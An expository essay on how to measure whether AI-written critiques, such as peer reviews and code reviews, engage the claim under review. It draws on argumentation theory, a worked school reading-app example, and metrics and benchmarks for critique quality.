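# Measuring whether AI-generated critiques engage the claim under review

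## What it means for a critique to engage a claim

A critique is a text that gives reasons against a claim, an argument or a piece of work, such as a peer review of a scientific paper or a programmer's review of a colleague's code. A critique engages a claim when it addresses what the text under review says, at a point that matters, with a reason specific to that text. Many critiques read well but don't do this, for example because the reviewer misread the claim or criticized a detail that doesn't affect it.

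This has become a practical problem because language models now write very large numbers of critiques. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports that a detector flagged about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. In software, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that an AI agent wrote and at least one AI agent reviewed. These were only 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests identified in the study, but cases where one product reviewed another product's code rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

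Models also critique other models' answers, often for readers who cannot check those answers themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI helps people supervise AI systems, including systems that may surpass humans. In one such method, an assistant points out flaws in a model's answer to a human rater. A rater who needs the assistant because they can't find the flaws alone will probably not notice when its critique misses the flaw that matters.

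Readers in this position do seem to rely on the model's output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 items about which the AI had low confidence. The AI had got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Seeing the outputs didn't help them on those items, though they did no worse than people working unaided. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the narrower range is what one would expect if the readers took their judgment from the critique.

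### Premises and the weight they carry

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The inference is the step from premises to conclusion. A critic can deny a premise, or grant every premise and deny that the conclusion follows.

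It matters whether the author asserted the premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments from mere implications. For example, "frogs are mammals" implies that frogs are not reptiles, but someone who points out this implication has not offered it as a reason to believe anything. A critic who replies that frogs are amphibians is refuting a premise that person never asserted.

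Premises also differ in how much the conclusion depends on them. A claim is load-bearing if the conclusion would fail or become much weaker if the claim were false. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on planning under uncertainty, Dewar singles out the assumptions in a plan that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

The importance of a premise depends on what other support the conclusion has. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 951 critiques with expert scores, gives a simple example. Suppose an author supports a conclusion with two independent premises, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish it. The conclusion then has a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. If a critic refutes one premise, that probability falls by a third, to 50%. If the conclusion needed both premises, refuting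 either one would leave the author with no argument.

### The reading-app report

Suppose a school district concludes in a report that a reading app improves comprehension and that schools should buy it. The district gives three premises: classes that used the app scored 6 points higher on a test than classes that did not, a lottery decided which classes got the app, and the test measures comprehension.

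The lottery matters a great deal here, because without it the 6 points might only mean that the better readers got the app. The validity of the test matters about as much, since a gain on a test of something else would not be evidence about comprehension. The district also assumes, without saying so, that a gain of 6 points is worth the price. A critic may fairly attack that assumption too, because the argument for buying the app depends on it.

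Six reviewers respond to the report:

- Broken lottery: a table in the appendix shows that principals moved several of their strongest classes into the app group after the draw, so the groups differed before anyone opened the app.
- Figure label: the axis of a bar chart reads "percent" where it should read "points".
- Replacing teachers: the claim that an app can replace teachers is false, because children need a person who knows them.
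- More robust analysis: the findings are interesting, but the district should support them with more robust analysis.
- Comparison group: did the district compare the app classes with any classes that went without the app?
- Bad reason against the lottery: the lottery undermines the result, because it left the choice of classes to chance instead of to teachers who know their pupils.

Only the broken-lottery critique gives the district good reason to withdraw its conclusion. The district never claimed that the app could replace teachers. The request for more robust analysis could be made of almost any study. As for the last critique, the district held a lottery to leave the choice to chance, because teachers might have picked their best readers.

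The answer to the comparison-group question is already in the report, which describes the classes that went without the app. Programmers get review comments like this too. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions in which developers had replied to an AI agent's review comment without marking it as resolved. In 12 of them, the code already dealt with the problem, and one developer pointed out that the check was four lines above.

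### Other virtues of a critique

A critique can be correct without engaging the claim. The figure-label reviewer is right, but the point doesn't affect the district's argument. A critique can also engage a claim and be wrong about it, as in an example from Cooper and colleagues. An author claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. (The problem is the second premise, which commits us to doing whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.) Three expert raters gave this critique full marks for the centrality of its target, but 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, meaning how far it succeeds against that target.

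With real papers, critiques that are correct but beside the point may be the bigger worry. Ghosh and colleagues had four recent models review 200 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that 62% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on a paper's appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. They think the models' points are often valid but far from the papers' main ideas. The evidence for this is weaker than those percentages suggest, because only about 14% of the models' weaknesses rested on the appendix alone, the human reviews concerned different papers, and nobody checked whether each weakness was correct or useful. The location of evidence is also a poor guide to what it bears on, since the table that discredits the district's lottery is in an appendix.

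A critique can be useful without engaging the claim. The district will be glad to correct its figure label, for example. Cynthia and colleagues also looked at 54,713 review comments by three AI coding agents and found that developers had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved. About a fifth of those resolved comments concerned documentation. Such a comment can save the next programmer an hour without giving any reason to think the code is wrong. Resolution is a loose measure of use, though, since a developer can close a thread without changing anything. A critique can also engage the claim without being useful. The broken-lottery critique would be just as good, but of little help, if it arrived after the district had signed a ten-year contract.

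The critique about replacing teachers would probably be the most persuasive at a public meeting. It is a straw man, an attack on a claim that the author did not make, and straw men are often persuasive because the substitute claim is easy to refute. Presentation also sways readers. When Jain and colleagues gave raters an AI fact-checking assistant, the raters relied on it too much if it displayed its explanation, verdict and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. So a score for how convincing people find a critique will partly measure its presentation. Models can also overrate critiques. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 overall, while the experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

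Many researchers score a model's critique by its resemblance to what human reviewers wrote. This goes wrong whenever the reviewers missed something. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. A model critique that identified the flaw would have resembled almost none of those reviews. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) asked models to criticize specific claims in papers, and over 80% of the resulting critiques raised a different issue from the human reviewer's. The paper notes that these critiques were not necessarily wrong, although many of the model critiques proved to be generic when inspected.

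A model can also imitate an expert's manner without focusing on what matters to an expert. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) prompted Gemma 3, an open Google model, to review 600 papers with an expert's concerns in mind. On a five-point scale of how elaborately the criticisms were argued, the model's average rose from 1.77 to 2.96, compared with 1.58 for human reviewers. The share of its criticisms that dealt with a paper's concepts, limitations or significance rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human share of 44.6%.

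### Measures

Suppose experts agree that a paper has 10 real problems. A model makes 8 criticisms, and 4 of them each identify a different one of the 10. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that hit a real problem, 4/8 or 0.5. Recall is the share of the real problems that the model found, 4/10 or 0.4. A model can raise its recall by complaining about everything, or its precision by making one safe complaint, so researchers often combine the two in a single score:

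F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case, F1 is 0.44. F1 can also measure agreement between two annotators if one annotator's answers are treated as correct. In a pilot by Ou and colleagues, experts identified which claims a given criticism disputed, and their average F1 against each other was only 0.285 for exact matches. A model's low F1 on that task may therefore be due as much to the task as to the model.

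Raw agreement between annotators flatters them, because two people who label at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yang and colleagues compared human labels with Gemma's on whether each of 150 criticisms concerned a higher-order matter. The labels matched on 78% of the criticisms, and kappa was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. On a more lopsided label, agreement rose to 80% but kappa fell to 0.46, because annotators agree more often by chance when most answers are "no". Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it handles larger groups of annotators and ordered scales.

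Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. For example, six critiques make 15 pairs. If a judge orders 12 pairs as the experts do and 3 the other way round, Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. A constant error does not change correlation, so a judge who scores every critique 0.3 higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them.

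When an experimenter plants a flaw, the detection rate is the share of reviews that find it, so if one review in 79 does, the rate is about 1.3%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items in which a reviewer finds fault anyway. The two rates need to be read together, because a reviewer who condemns everything detects every flaw. Both can be calculated from figures in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for model critics that checked solutions to programming-contest problems. In a pairing of two gpt-oss models, the critic rejected about 47% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the correct ones. In a pairing of two Qwen models, the figures were 73% and 5%. In a typical false alarm, the critic traced through the code incorrectly and based its objection on the faulty trace. A critic can do the same with a solution that is wrong for some other reason, and the rejection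 then counts as a detection even though the critique didn't identify the error.

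## What argumentation theory says about relevance and the duty to answer

An evaluator needs an account of when a reason bears on a claim in order to mark down a critic who rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason. Argumentation theory, a field shared by philosophers and communication scholars, has several such accounts. The theorists who developed them mostly had debates, trials and essays in mind, and they disagree about how much a critic owes the person criticized.

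### Relevance

Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, call a statement probatively relevant to a claim if it belongs to some chain of argument for or against that claim. They take an example from a logic textbook in which a woman says that Brand X coffee tastes better than Brand Y. Someone replies that she is mistaken, because the maker of Brand X also made a product that killed thousands of children. The reply is topically relevant, since it shares a subject with her claim, but it is not probatively relevant, because it does nothing to prove or disprove a claim about taste.

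A single reply can have both kinds of relevance. When a novelist wrote of "grimy Windsor", a Canadian senator from the city protested that it had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working and tolerant people. The flower park is some evidence against grime, but the schools and the people are relevant only in that they belong to the same city. A program that compares a critique's vocabulary with a paper's can measure only topical relevance, so it would give a fairly high score to the reviewer who told the school district that an app can't replace teachers.

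The definition of probative relevance is loose, because a determined reader can nearly always build a chain of inferences from a statement to the disputed conclusion. For example, a statement about a city's fine schools can be linked to a conclusion about its streets, because a city that pays for fine schools may also pay for street cleaning. Walton and Macagno describe a software tool that searches for such a chain and fills gaps with premises the audience accepts, so relevance depends partly on the audience. Two raters who fill the gaps differently will disagree about whether a critique is relevant, even if both are careful.

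Linguists often use "relevance" in another sense, which comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. In this sense, information is relevant to a hearer if it changes what the hearer believes and takes little effort to process. The news about the coffee company easily meets this definition, which is why Walton and Macagno think it is the wrong one for judging arguments. An evaluator who asks readers whether they found a critique informative is measuring something close to this kind of relevance.

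One can also ask whether a reason changes the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the district thought beforehand that its reading app had an even chance of working, and that a trial like the district's shows a gain 80% of the time if an app works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Having seen a gain, the district should put the probability that the app works at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94%

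A reviewer now points out that only one reading app in five works. The same calculation gives 80% when it starts from 20% instead of 50%. The district should take this point seriously, but the reviewer could have made it without reading the report. A reviewer can therefore give a reason that bears on the conclusion without engaging the argument for it.

An older approach judges relevance by the issue in dispute. Walton and Macagno trace it to Hermagoras, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, who held that a persuasive speech needs one central proposition, which determines which arguments are relevant. A man on trial for theft can deny that he took the thing, say that it was his own, or say that it was a weapon he took from a lunatic. Each defence would help settle the charge. Evidence that he is generous to his neighbours might make theft slightly less probable, but it would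 not rebut any element of the charge.

Walton's *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue* gives a test for relevance. The evaluator identifies the thesis that the parties agreed to discuss, then follows the argument forward to see whether it leads to that thesis. Walton separates relevance from truth, so a false premise can still be relevant if it would support the conclusion were it true. He also allows for discussions in which only one side has a thesis to prove and the other wins by raising enough doubt. Most reviewers are on the doubting side, so a critique can help settle the issue without showing that the conclusion is false.

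The issue depends on what people are trying to do. *Trust, relevance, and arguments* makes this point about kinds of dialogue, noting that a remark relevant in a quarrel may not be relevant when the same two people are deciding on a course of action. If the coffee drinkers were choosing which brand to buy, the company's record would matter a great deal. The district's report has two conclusions, that the app improves comprehension and that schools should buy it. An objection that a free app works just as well is irrelevant to the first conclusion but central to the second. Raters who haven't agreed on which conclusion is under review will score that objection differently.

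### The standpoint that the author advanced

The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion for resolving a difference of opinion. It has ten rules, and a fallacy is a violation of one of them. The encyclopedia article *Pragma dialectic* lists a freedom rule, under which nobody may prevent another person from casting doubt on a standpoint, and a burden of proof rule, under which anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it on request. The third rule bears most directly on critiques. In the wording that Walton quotes, an attack must "relate to the standpoint that has really been advanced by the protagonist". Another rule extends this to unstated premises, which a critic may not falsely attribute to the author.

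These rules prohibit the critique about replacing teachers and permit an attack on the district's unstated assumption that 6 points are worth the price. But they also permit the request for "more robust analysis" and the complaint that the lottery left the choice of classes to chance, both of which cast doubt on something the district asserted. The rules were meant to keep a discussion fair, but a critique can follow all of them and still be generic or plainly weak.

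### Denying a premise, the conclusion or the link

Some reasons support a conclusion but can lose their force when more information comes in. The philosopher John Pollock called this new information a defeater and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, is a reason to doubt that the premises have their usual connection to the conclusion in this case. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You lose your reason to think the object is red, but you gain no reason to think it isn't, since red things also look red under red light.

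Here are three new critics of the reading-app report:

- Wrong test: the test measures vocabulary, not comprehension.
- Second trial: an equally careful trial in the next district found no gain from the same app.
- Extra reading: the app classes got an additional half hour of reading every day, and the other classes did not.

The wrong-test critic denies a premise, and the second-trial critic gives a reason to deny the conclusion. The extra-reading critic disputes nothing that the district stated, but objects that half an hour of extra reading a day could have produced the 6-point difference without the app. This critic accepts that the app classes scored 6 points higher and that a lottery chose them, and can also grant that the test is an excellent measure of comprehension and that the app works.

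Suppose that with the extra reading a gain would appear 90% of the time if the app works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the app works then falls from 94% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. That is barely above the district's starting point of 50%, so its own trial provides almost no evidence. The second trial lowers the probability less. A trial of that quality finds no gain 20% of the time if an app works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so adding its result to the district's own lowers the probability from 94% to 77%. With other numbers, the second trial could have the larger effect. But an undercutter can remove all the support that an argument provides, whereas contrary evidence has to be weighed against that support.

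An undercutter weakens only the argument it targets. If the district had a second, independent study in its favour, the extra-reading critique would leave that study untouched. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter threatens a belief only if the believer also has a belief about what the first belief is based on. Casullo rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2016). Whoever is right about beliefs, a reviewer who attacks a link needs to know which link the author's conclusion rests on.

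Undercutters are hard to handle when annotators must record which claim a critique disputes. If they must choose from the sentences of the report, none fits the extra-reading critique. One remedy is to add a premise stating that the other premises, taken together, are a good reason for the conclusion. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) call this the connection premise in *The burden of criticism*. Adding it to the list gives the critique a target, but it also gives one to every complaint that the author "hasn't shown" something. Annotators would still have to check that the critic says what is wrong with the link between the premises and the conclusion.

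### Straw men and weak men

A straw man usually distorts what the author said, but in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified a form that does not. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) distinguishes the two. In the representation form, the critic misstates an opponent's argument. In the selection form, which later authors call the weak man, the critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole.

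The same thing can happen within a single text. Suppose the district's report also quotes three pupils who say that the app made them better readers. A critic quotes the pupils correctly, explains that three volunteers prove nothing about thousands of children, and concludes that the case for the app fails. The critic is right about the pupils but never mentions the trial, on which the district's case depends. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes that a weak man can rest on "scrupulously accurate" depictions of the arguments under attack.

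According to The Non Sequitur's *The weak man*, a blog post about the fallacy, such a critic relies on an unstated claim that the refuted argument is the only one available. So the same paragraph would contain no fallacy and make only a minor correction if the critic had concluded that the quotations add nothing and the district should drop them. A rater therefore has to consider the critic's conclusion as well as the criticism itself.

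An evaluator can catch many distortions by comparing the critic's summary with the passage it summarizes, but this check doesn't catch the weak man. In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) argue that all forms of the fallacy misrepresent the overall state of a dispute, and that detecting this requires knowing what a correct representation would be. For a critique of one paper, that means knowing the paper's other arguments and how much each contributes. Raters who see only the critique and the passage it quotes don't have that information.

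Aikin and Casey also describe a hollow man, which is an attack on an argument that nobody in particular has made. The critique about replacing teachers would be one if the reviewer had attributed the idea to unnamed "enthusiasts for technology". *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016), an earlier article, describes the iron man, in which someone inappropriately makes an opponent's argument stronger than it is. A reviewer who assumes that the district must have given both groups the same reading time, because any competent researcher would, makes this mistake and can miss a fatal flaw in the argument.

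### The author's duty to answer objections

The Canadian philosopher Ralph Johnson thinks an author must do more than give premises that support a conclusion. *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?* (2010) summarizes his book *Manifest Rationality* (2000), in which he calls the premises and conclusion an argument's "illative core". A complete argument also has a "dialectical tier", where the author answers objections and deals with rival positions. Johnson reasons that people argue about matters on which they disagree, so a rational audience will know of objections and will rightly withhold its agreement until it sees how the author handles them. He adds that an arguer must be seen to be rational, and someone who ignores a well-known objection doesn't appear so.

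In *Arguing Forever?*, Govier (1997) finds the idea of a duty to answer objections attractive. Her reason is that acceptable premises can give good grounds for a conclusion that is still false, so someone else may have an equally respectable argument for the opposite. She also cites psychologist Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people about the causes of school failure, unemployment and repeated crime. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view. Authors who have that difficulty will need critics to supply the objections.

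But Govier sees a regress, because the reply to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, the reply needs one too, and so do the arguments in that tier. In a later version of her objection, which Johnson quotes in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), she calls this "a staircase that mounts forever". Timing is also a problem. An author could spend years answering every known objection, finish on November 30, and face a new one on December 1.

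Govier's solution is to lower the standard and tie it to a particular time. An author who has made an Exhaustive Case at a given time has answered every objection raised before then. For a Good Case, the author needs to answer only the significant ones. Govier doesn't think this removes the regress, and she admits in a note that it is probably indefinitely long. This may be tolerable for judging critiques, because a reviewer always has a particular version of a text and can ask whether its author dealt with the objections they should have known about.

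Johnson has answered the regress in several ways. *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations* (Johnson, 1999) separates writing an argument from revising it later. While writing, an author must anticipate objections, within the limits of what someone in that position can be expected to know. When revising, the author has actual objections to deal with. In 2002 Johnson added that only the paradigm case of an argument needs a dialectical tier. He also argued that premises threaten a similar regress, since one can ask for support for each premise and then for support for that support, and that whatever stops the regress of premises should also stop the original one. The appeal to the paradigm case is his weakest answer, because he notes Hans Hansen's objection that the regress returns for arguments that do need a tier, but doesn't answer it. Aikin has defended the tier using the notion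 of defeat, on the grounds that an arguer has to defeat the defeaters if the argument is to give its hearers a justification.

It is harder to say which objections deserve an answer. Govier's rough guide is that an objection is significant if it would refute the position or make the argument worthless. An objection is also significant if the audience takes it seriously, and it then needs a reply even if the author finds it silly. Govier included the audience because she worried that authors would otherwise judge significance for themselves, with an obvious bias in their own favour.

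Johnson (1997), in *Commentary on Govier*, doubts that the audience can play this role, because audiences disagree among themselves and may all miss a good objection. He adds that authors need to answer types of objection, so one reply can serve for twenty people who make the same point. Two years later he proposed that an objection is serious if the critic supports it with an argument, it makes the author's argument appear wrong, and it is aimed at a crucial premise.

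These proposals lead to different conclusions about the critics of the reading app. If parents at a public meeting are angry about replacing teachers, the district owes them an answer on Govier's account but not on Johnson's, because none of the report's premises is about replacing teachers. The extra-reading critique would destroy the argument if correct, so Govier would call it significant. It is harder to fit into Johnson's 1999 version, which he deliberately limited to objections against premises. He could include it by counting the connection between premises and conclusion as a crucial premise, and he probably should, because otherwise his definition would exclude some of the most damaging objections.

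Both authors list objections that deserve a reply, but an objection can deserve a reply without engaging the argument. For example, a writer may have to write pages in response to a popular misunderstanding. The lack of a reply is also poor evidence that a critique failed to engage the argument. Johnson describes how L. Jonathan Cohen attacked the idea of illocutionary force, roughly what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. John Searle, whose theory of language relied on that idea, responded in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted". Johnson considers the objection serious and the response far from adequate. Measuring engagement by the length of authors' replies would have given Cohen's article a score close to zero.

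### The critic's duties

Theorists have paid more attention to what authors owe than to what critics owe, and van Laar and Krabbe set out to correct this. They describe several ways of criticizing a claim, which differ in how much help they give the author in answering. Applied to the claim that the app improves comprehension, these include:

- A pure challenge: "Why should we believe that?"
- A bound challenge: "Why should we believe that? What if the app classes spent more time reading?"
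- A weak denial: "I don't think you will be able to show that."
- A strong denial with an argument: "It doesn't, because a careful trial in the next district found no gain."

The district learns from the pure challenge that it must produce an argument, but not what kind. From the bound challenge, it also learns what to address. It can show that reading times were equal, or that the difference was too small to matter. Van Laar and Krabbe call this quality "directiveness". It is an imperfect measure of specificity, because a challenge can be directive without being specific to the study. For example, "What if your sample was too small?" is a bound challenge, but a reviewer could put it to most studies without reading them.

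A critic's obligations depend on the kind of criticism. A critic who denies a claim must argue for the denial if asked, but one who only doubts the claim has no such duty. An author who demands that a doubter prove the opposite is unfairly shifting the burden of proof. Van Laar and Krabbe hold that a doubter must still explain the doubt when it challenges a presumption, meaning something that both sides had agreed on or that their field takes for granted. In their example, a biologist who doubts that life requires phosphorus must explain why when asked. In other cases, they consider an explanation better but not required.

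Johnson is stricter than van Laar and Krabbe. He holds that critics must be as visibly rational as authors, and that an objection without a supporting argument creates no duty to respond. He would therefore treat the question about extra reading time as an undeveloped objection, while van Laar and Krabbe would already count it as useful criticism because the district knows what it has to rule out. Who carries the burden of proof after a critic asks such a question is a separate dispute. Van Laar and Krabbe's rule seems better for a reviewer who has no access to the school timetables. Johnson's rule protects authors from having to answer endless questions, which matters more when a language model can produce fifty in a minute.

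Van Laar and Krabbe's rules assume a conversation in which the author can ask the critic to explain. A written review often gives the author little chance to do so, and if the paper is already published, the author may never meet the reviewer. The review then has to include the explanation that would be optional in conversation, or the author has nothing to answer. In a published commentary on van Laar and Krabbe, Marcelo Dascal objects that a critic has no duty to help the author when the purpose of the exchange is victory. His objection limits where the theory applies more than it undermines the theory. An evaluator should expect less help from a critic whose task is to win a debate than from one whose task is to improve a paper.

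The critic must also take account of answers that the author has already given. Authors have a duty to deal with standard criticisms, and Johnson quotes the philosopher Henry Johnstone, who thought that a critic is under "a similar obligation." John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, one of Johnson's main examples in 2002, contains such an answer. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He then considers the objection that a government that forbids the spread of error assumes no more infallibility than when it acts on its own judgment in anything else. He answers that it assumes very much more, and gives his reasons.

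A critic who now raises that objection to Mill as if it were new has represented the claim correctly, chosen one that matters, and made an objection specific to Mill's argument. But the objection fails to engage the text, because Mill's case now also depends on his reply, which the critic has not disputed. The district's reviewers could do the same. If the report explains that the other classes spent the same additional half hour reading printed books, a reviewer who raises the extra-reading objection has to show that this explanation is false or insufficient.

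## Critical questions as a test of a critique

To judge whether a critic has raised the right objection, an evaluator needs some idea of what the right objections would be. *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, catalogues some sixty schemes, or common patterns of reasoning that support a conclusion without proving it. Examples include arguing from an analogy or from a cause to its effect. For each scheme, the book lists possible objections as critical questions, which test the points where arguments of that kind tend to fail.

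### Argument from expert opinion

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give the example of someone who tells you that you don't need sunscreen today, because Dr. Smith says it isn't necessary in May. This is an argument from expert opinion. It has two premises, that the source is an expert in the relevant field and that the source made the claim, and it concludes that the claim is plausibly true. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, list six critical questions for the scheme. Applied to Dr. Smith, they are roughly:

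- Credibility: how credible is Dr. Smith as an expert?
- Field: is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care, or in something else?
- Content: what exactly did Dr. Smith say, and does it imply that you can go without sunscreen today?
- Reliability: is Dr. Smith trustworthy, or perhaps biased?
- Consistency: do other experts in skin care agree?
- Evidence: does the evidence about the sun in May support the claim?

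A different argument for the same conclusion calls for different questions. If the speaker instead says they went without sunscreen yesterday and were fine, that is an argument from analogy. A critic should then ask whether today's weather is similar, whether you will spend as long outside, and whether your skin is like the speaker's. Dr. Smith's possible bias no longer matters. The scheme therefore helps an evaluator rule out some objections as well as look for others.

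### What a question does to an argument

Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what happens when a critic asks "Might Dr. Smith be biased?" and adds nothing. On the "shifting burden" theory, the question defeats the argument until the arguer answers it. On the "backup evidence" theory, the question has no effect unless the critic has some evidence of bias. The shifting burden theory makes criticism very easy, since anyone can read questions off a list. But the backup evidence theory lets arguers ignore fair questions that only they can answer.

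Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, are closer to the shifting burden theory, but they make the burden easy to meet. A question suspends the argument, a brief answer can restore it, and the critic must then show that the answer is unsatisfactory. Their main example is practical reasoning, in which someone argues for an action as a means to a goal. One critical question here is whether there are other means. If the critic is only probing, the arguer can reply that they can't think of any and invite the critic to name one. If the critic means the question as an objection, it implies that another means exists, and the critic has to say what it is. The school district could answer "Are there other ways to improve comprehension?" in a sentence.

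Gordon and colleagues make the burden depend on the subject of the question instead of on how the critic asks it. In Carneades, their computational model of argument, each critical question becomes a premise of the argument, and there are three kinds of premise:

| Kind of premise | Who has to support it | In the argument from expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The arguer, even before anyone questions it | The source is an expert in the field and made the claim |
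| Assumption | The arguer, but only once someone questions it | The expert is credible and has evidence for the claim |
| Exception | The critic | The expert is unreliable, or other experts disagree |

If a critic asks whether Dr. Smith's claim rests on evidence, the person who cited Dr. Smith must answer. But asking whether Dr. Smith is biased does not defeat the argument unless the critic offers evidence of bias. Gordon and colleagues reason that it is easier to produce an instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there has never been one, and that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. They regard who bears the burden as a policy choice that can differ between domains.

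By the same principle, the district has to answer the question about extra reading time even if the reviewer gives no reason for asking it, but a reviewer who asks whether the district made up its test scores should have to give a reason for the suspicion.

Walton and Godden say that the critical questions are not exhaustive, and that even if the arguer answers them all, other considerations may still count against the conclusion.

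### Questions from theory and questions from models

In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) found gaps in the lists by comparing them with questions written by language models. They used 21 passages from political debates. Filling in the 2008 book's question templates with words from each passage gave them 129 questions, and two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote another 495. They kept a question only if it was relevant to the passage, they could tie it to an argument there, and its answer could make that argument less acceptable. Only 28% of the models' questions met these criteria. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt made Zephyr's output worse. A third of its questions, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?", were then general enough to fit any argument.

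The models' valid questions often covered different subjects from the theory's template questions. About 16% were about the definition of a term, compared with none of the template questions. Possible exceptions were the subject of 18% of the template questions but only 3% of the models'. Only a quarter of the models' valid questions had a counterpart among the templates. In one passage, a speaker on *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme, argued that money had not flowed into industry because a form of capitalism was not producing "sufficient surpluses". One template question was whether other factors could have interfered, while a model's question was how one would define and measure a sufficient surplus. Both are reasonable, but an evaluator who relied only on the templates would have given the model no credit.

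Newer models also seem to ask about definitions more often than experts do. For *Assessing Cognitive Alignment between Large Language Models and Humans* (March 2026), Pothong, Reisert and colleagues asked experts and two GPT models for the five most important questions about each of 20 short arguments. Vague or ambiguous terms were the subject of 30% of GPT-5's questions and 18% of the experts'. The paper also stresses that the models neglected the perspectives of other stakeholders, but that difference was only 15% against 13%, or a couple of questions in a sample of this size.

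A request for a definition can address a point central to an argument. If the district used "comprehension" to mean the ability to recall words, its conclusion would be much less interesting. But a model can ask for the definition of almost any noun without having understood the argument, so the number of such questions is weak evidence of engagement.

### The benchmark

Calvo Figueras and Agerri used both sources to build their 2025 benchmark because the two complement each other. They started with 220 passages in which earlier researchers had marked the argumentation schemes: 98 from the 2016 US presidential debates, 83 from online comments about airline policies, 25 from *The Moral Maze* and 14 from Reddit. The average passage is 738 characters long and contains about three schemes. The templates and a newer model, Llama 3, supplied 4,976 questions, or about 22 per passage.

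Journalists and fact-checkers who specialize in misinformation gave each question one of three labels:

- Useful: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the passage.
- Unhelpful: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- Invalid: the question can't challenge the arguments, because it reasons badly, is unrelated to the passage, introduces new concepts, would fit any text, or isn't critical.

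Annotators labelled 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. Two annotators reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.54, after three rounds of work on the guidelines. To help raise agreement, annotators had to give a reason whenever they judged a question not useful.

The labels penalize questions that misread the speaker or are generic, but they don't account for how much the challenged argument matters. Three good questions about the pupils the district quoted would get full marks, even if none addressed the trial.

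A useful question also only needs a possible answer that would weaken the argument. "Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care?" could count as useful even if Dr. Smith is a leading dermatologist. In Walton and Godden's terms, the benchmark gives credit for probing. A high score is evidence that a model can find possible weaknesses in an argument, but not that it can show they are real.

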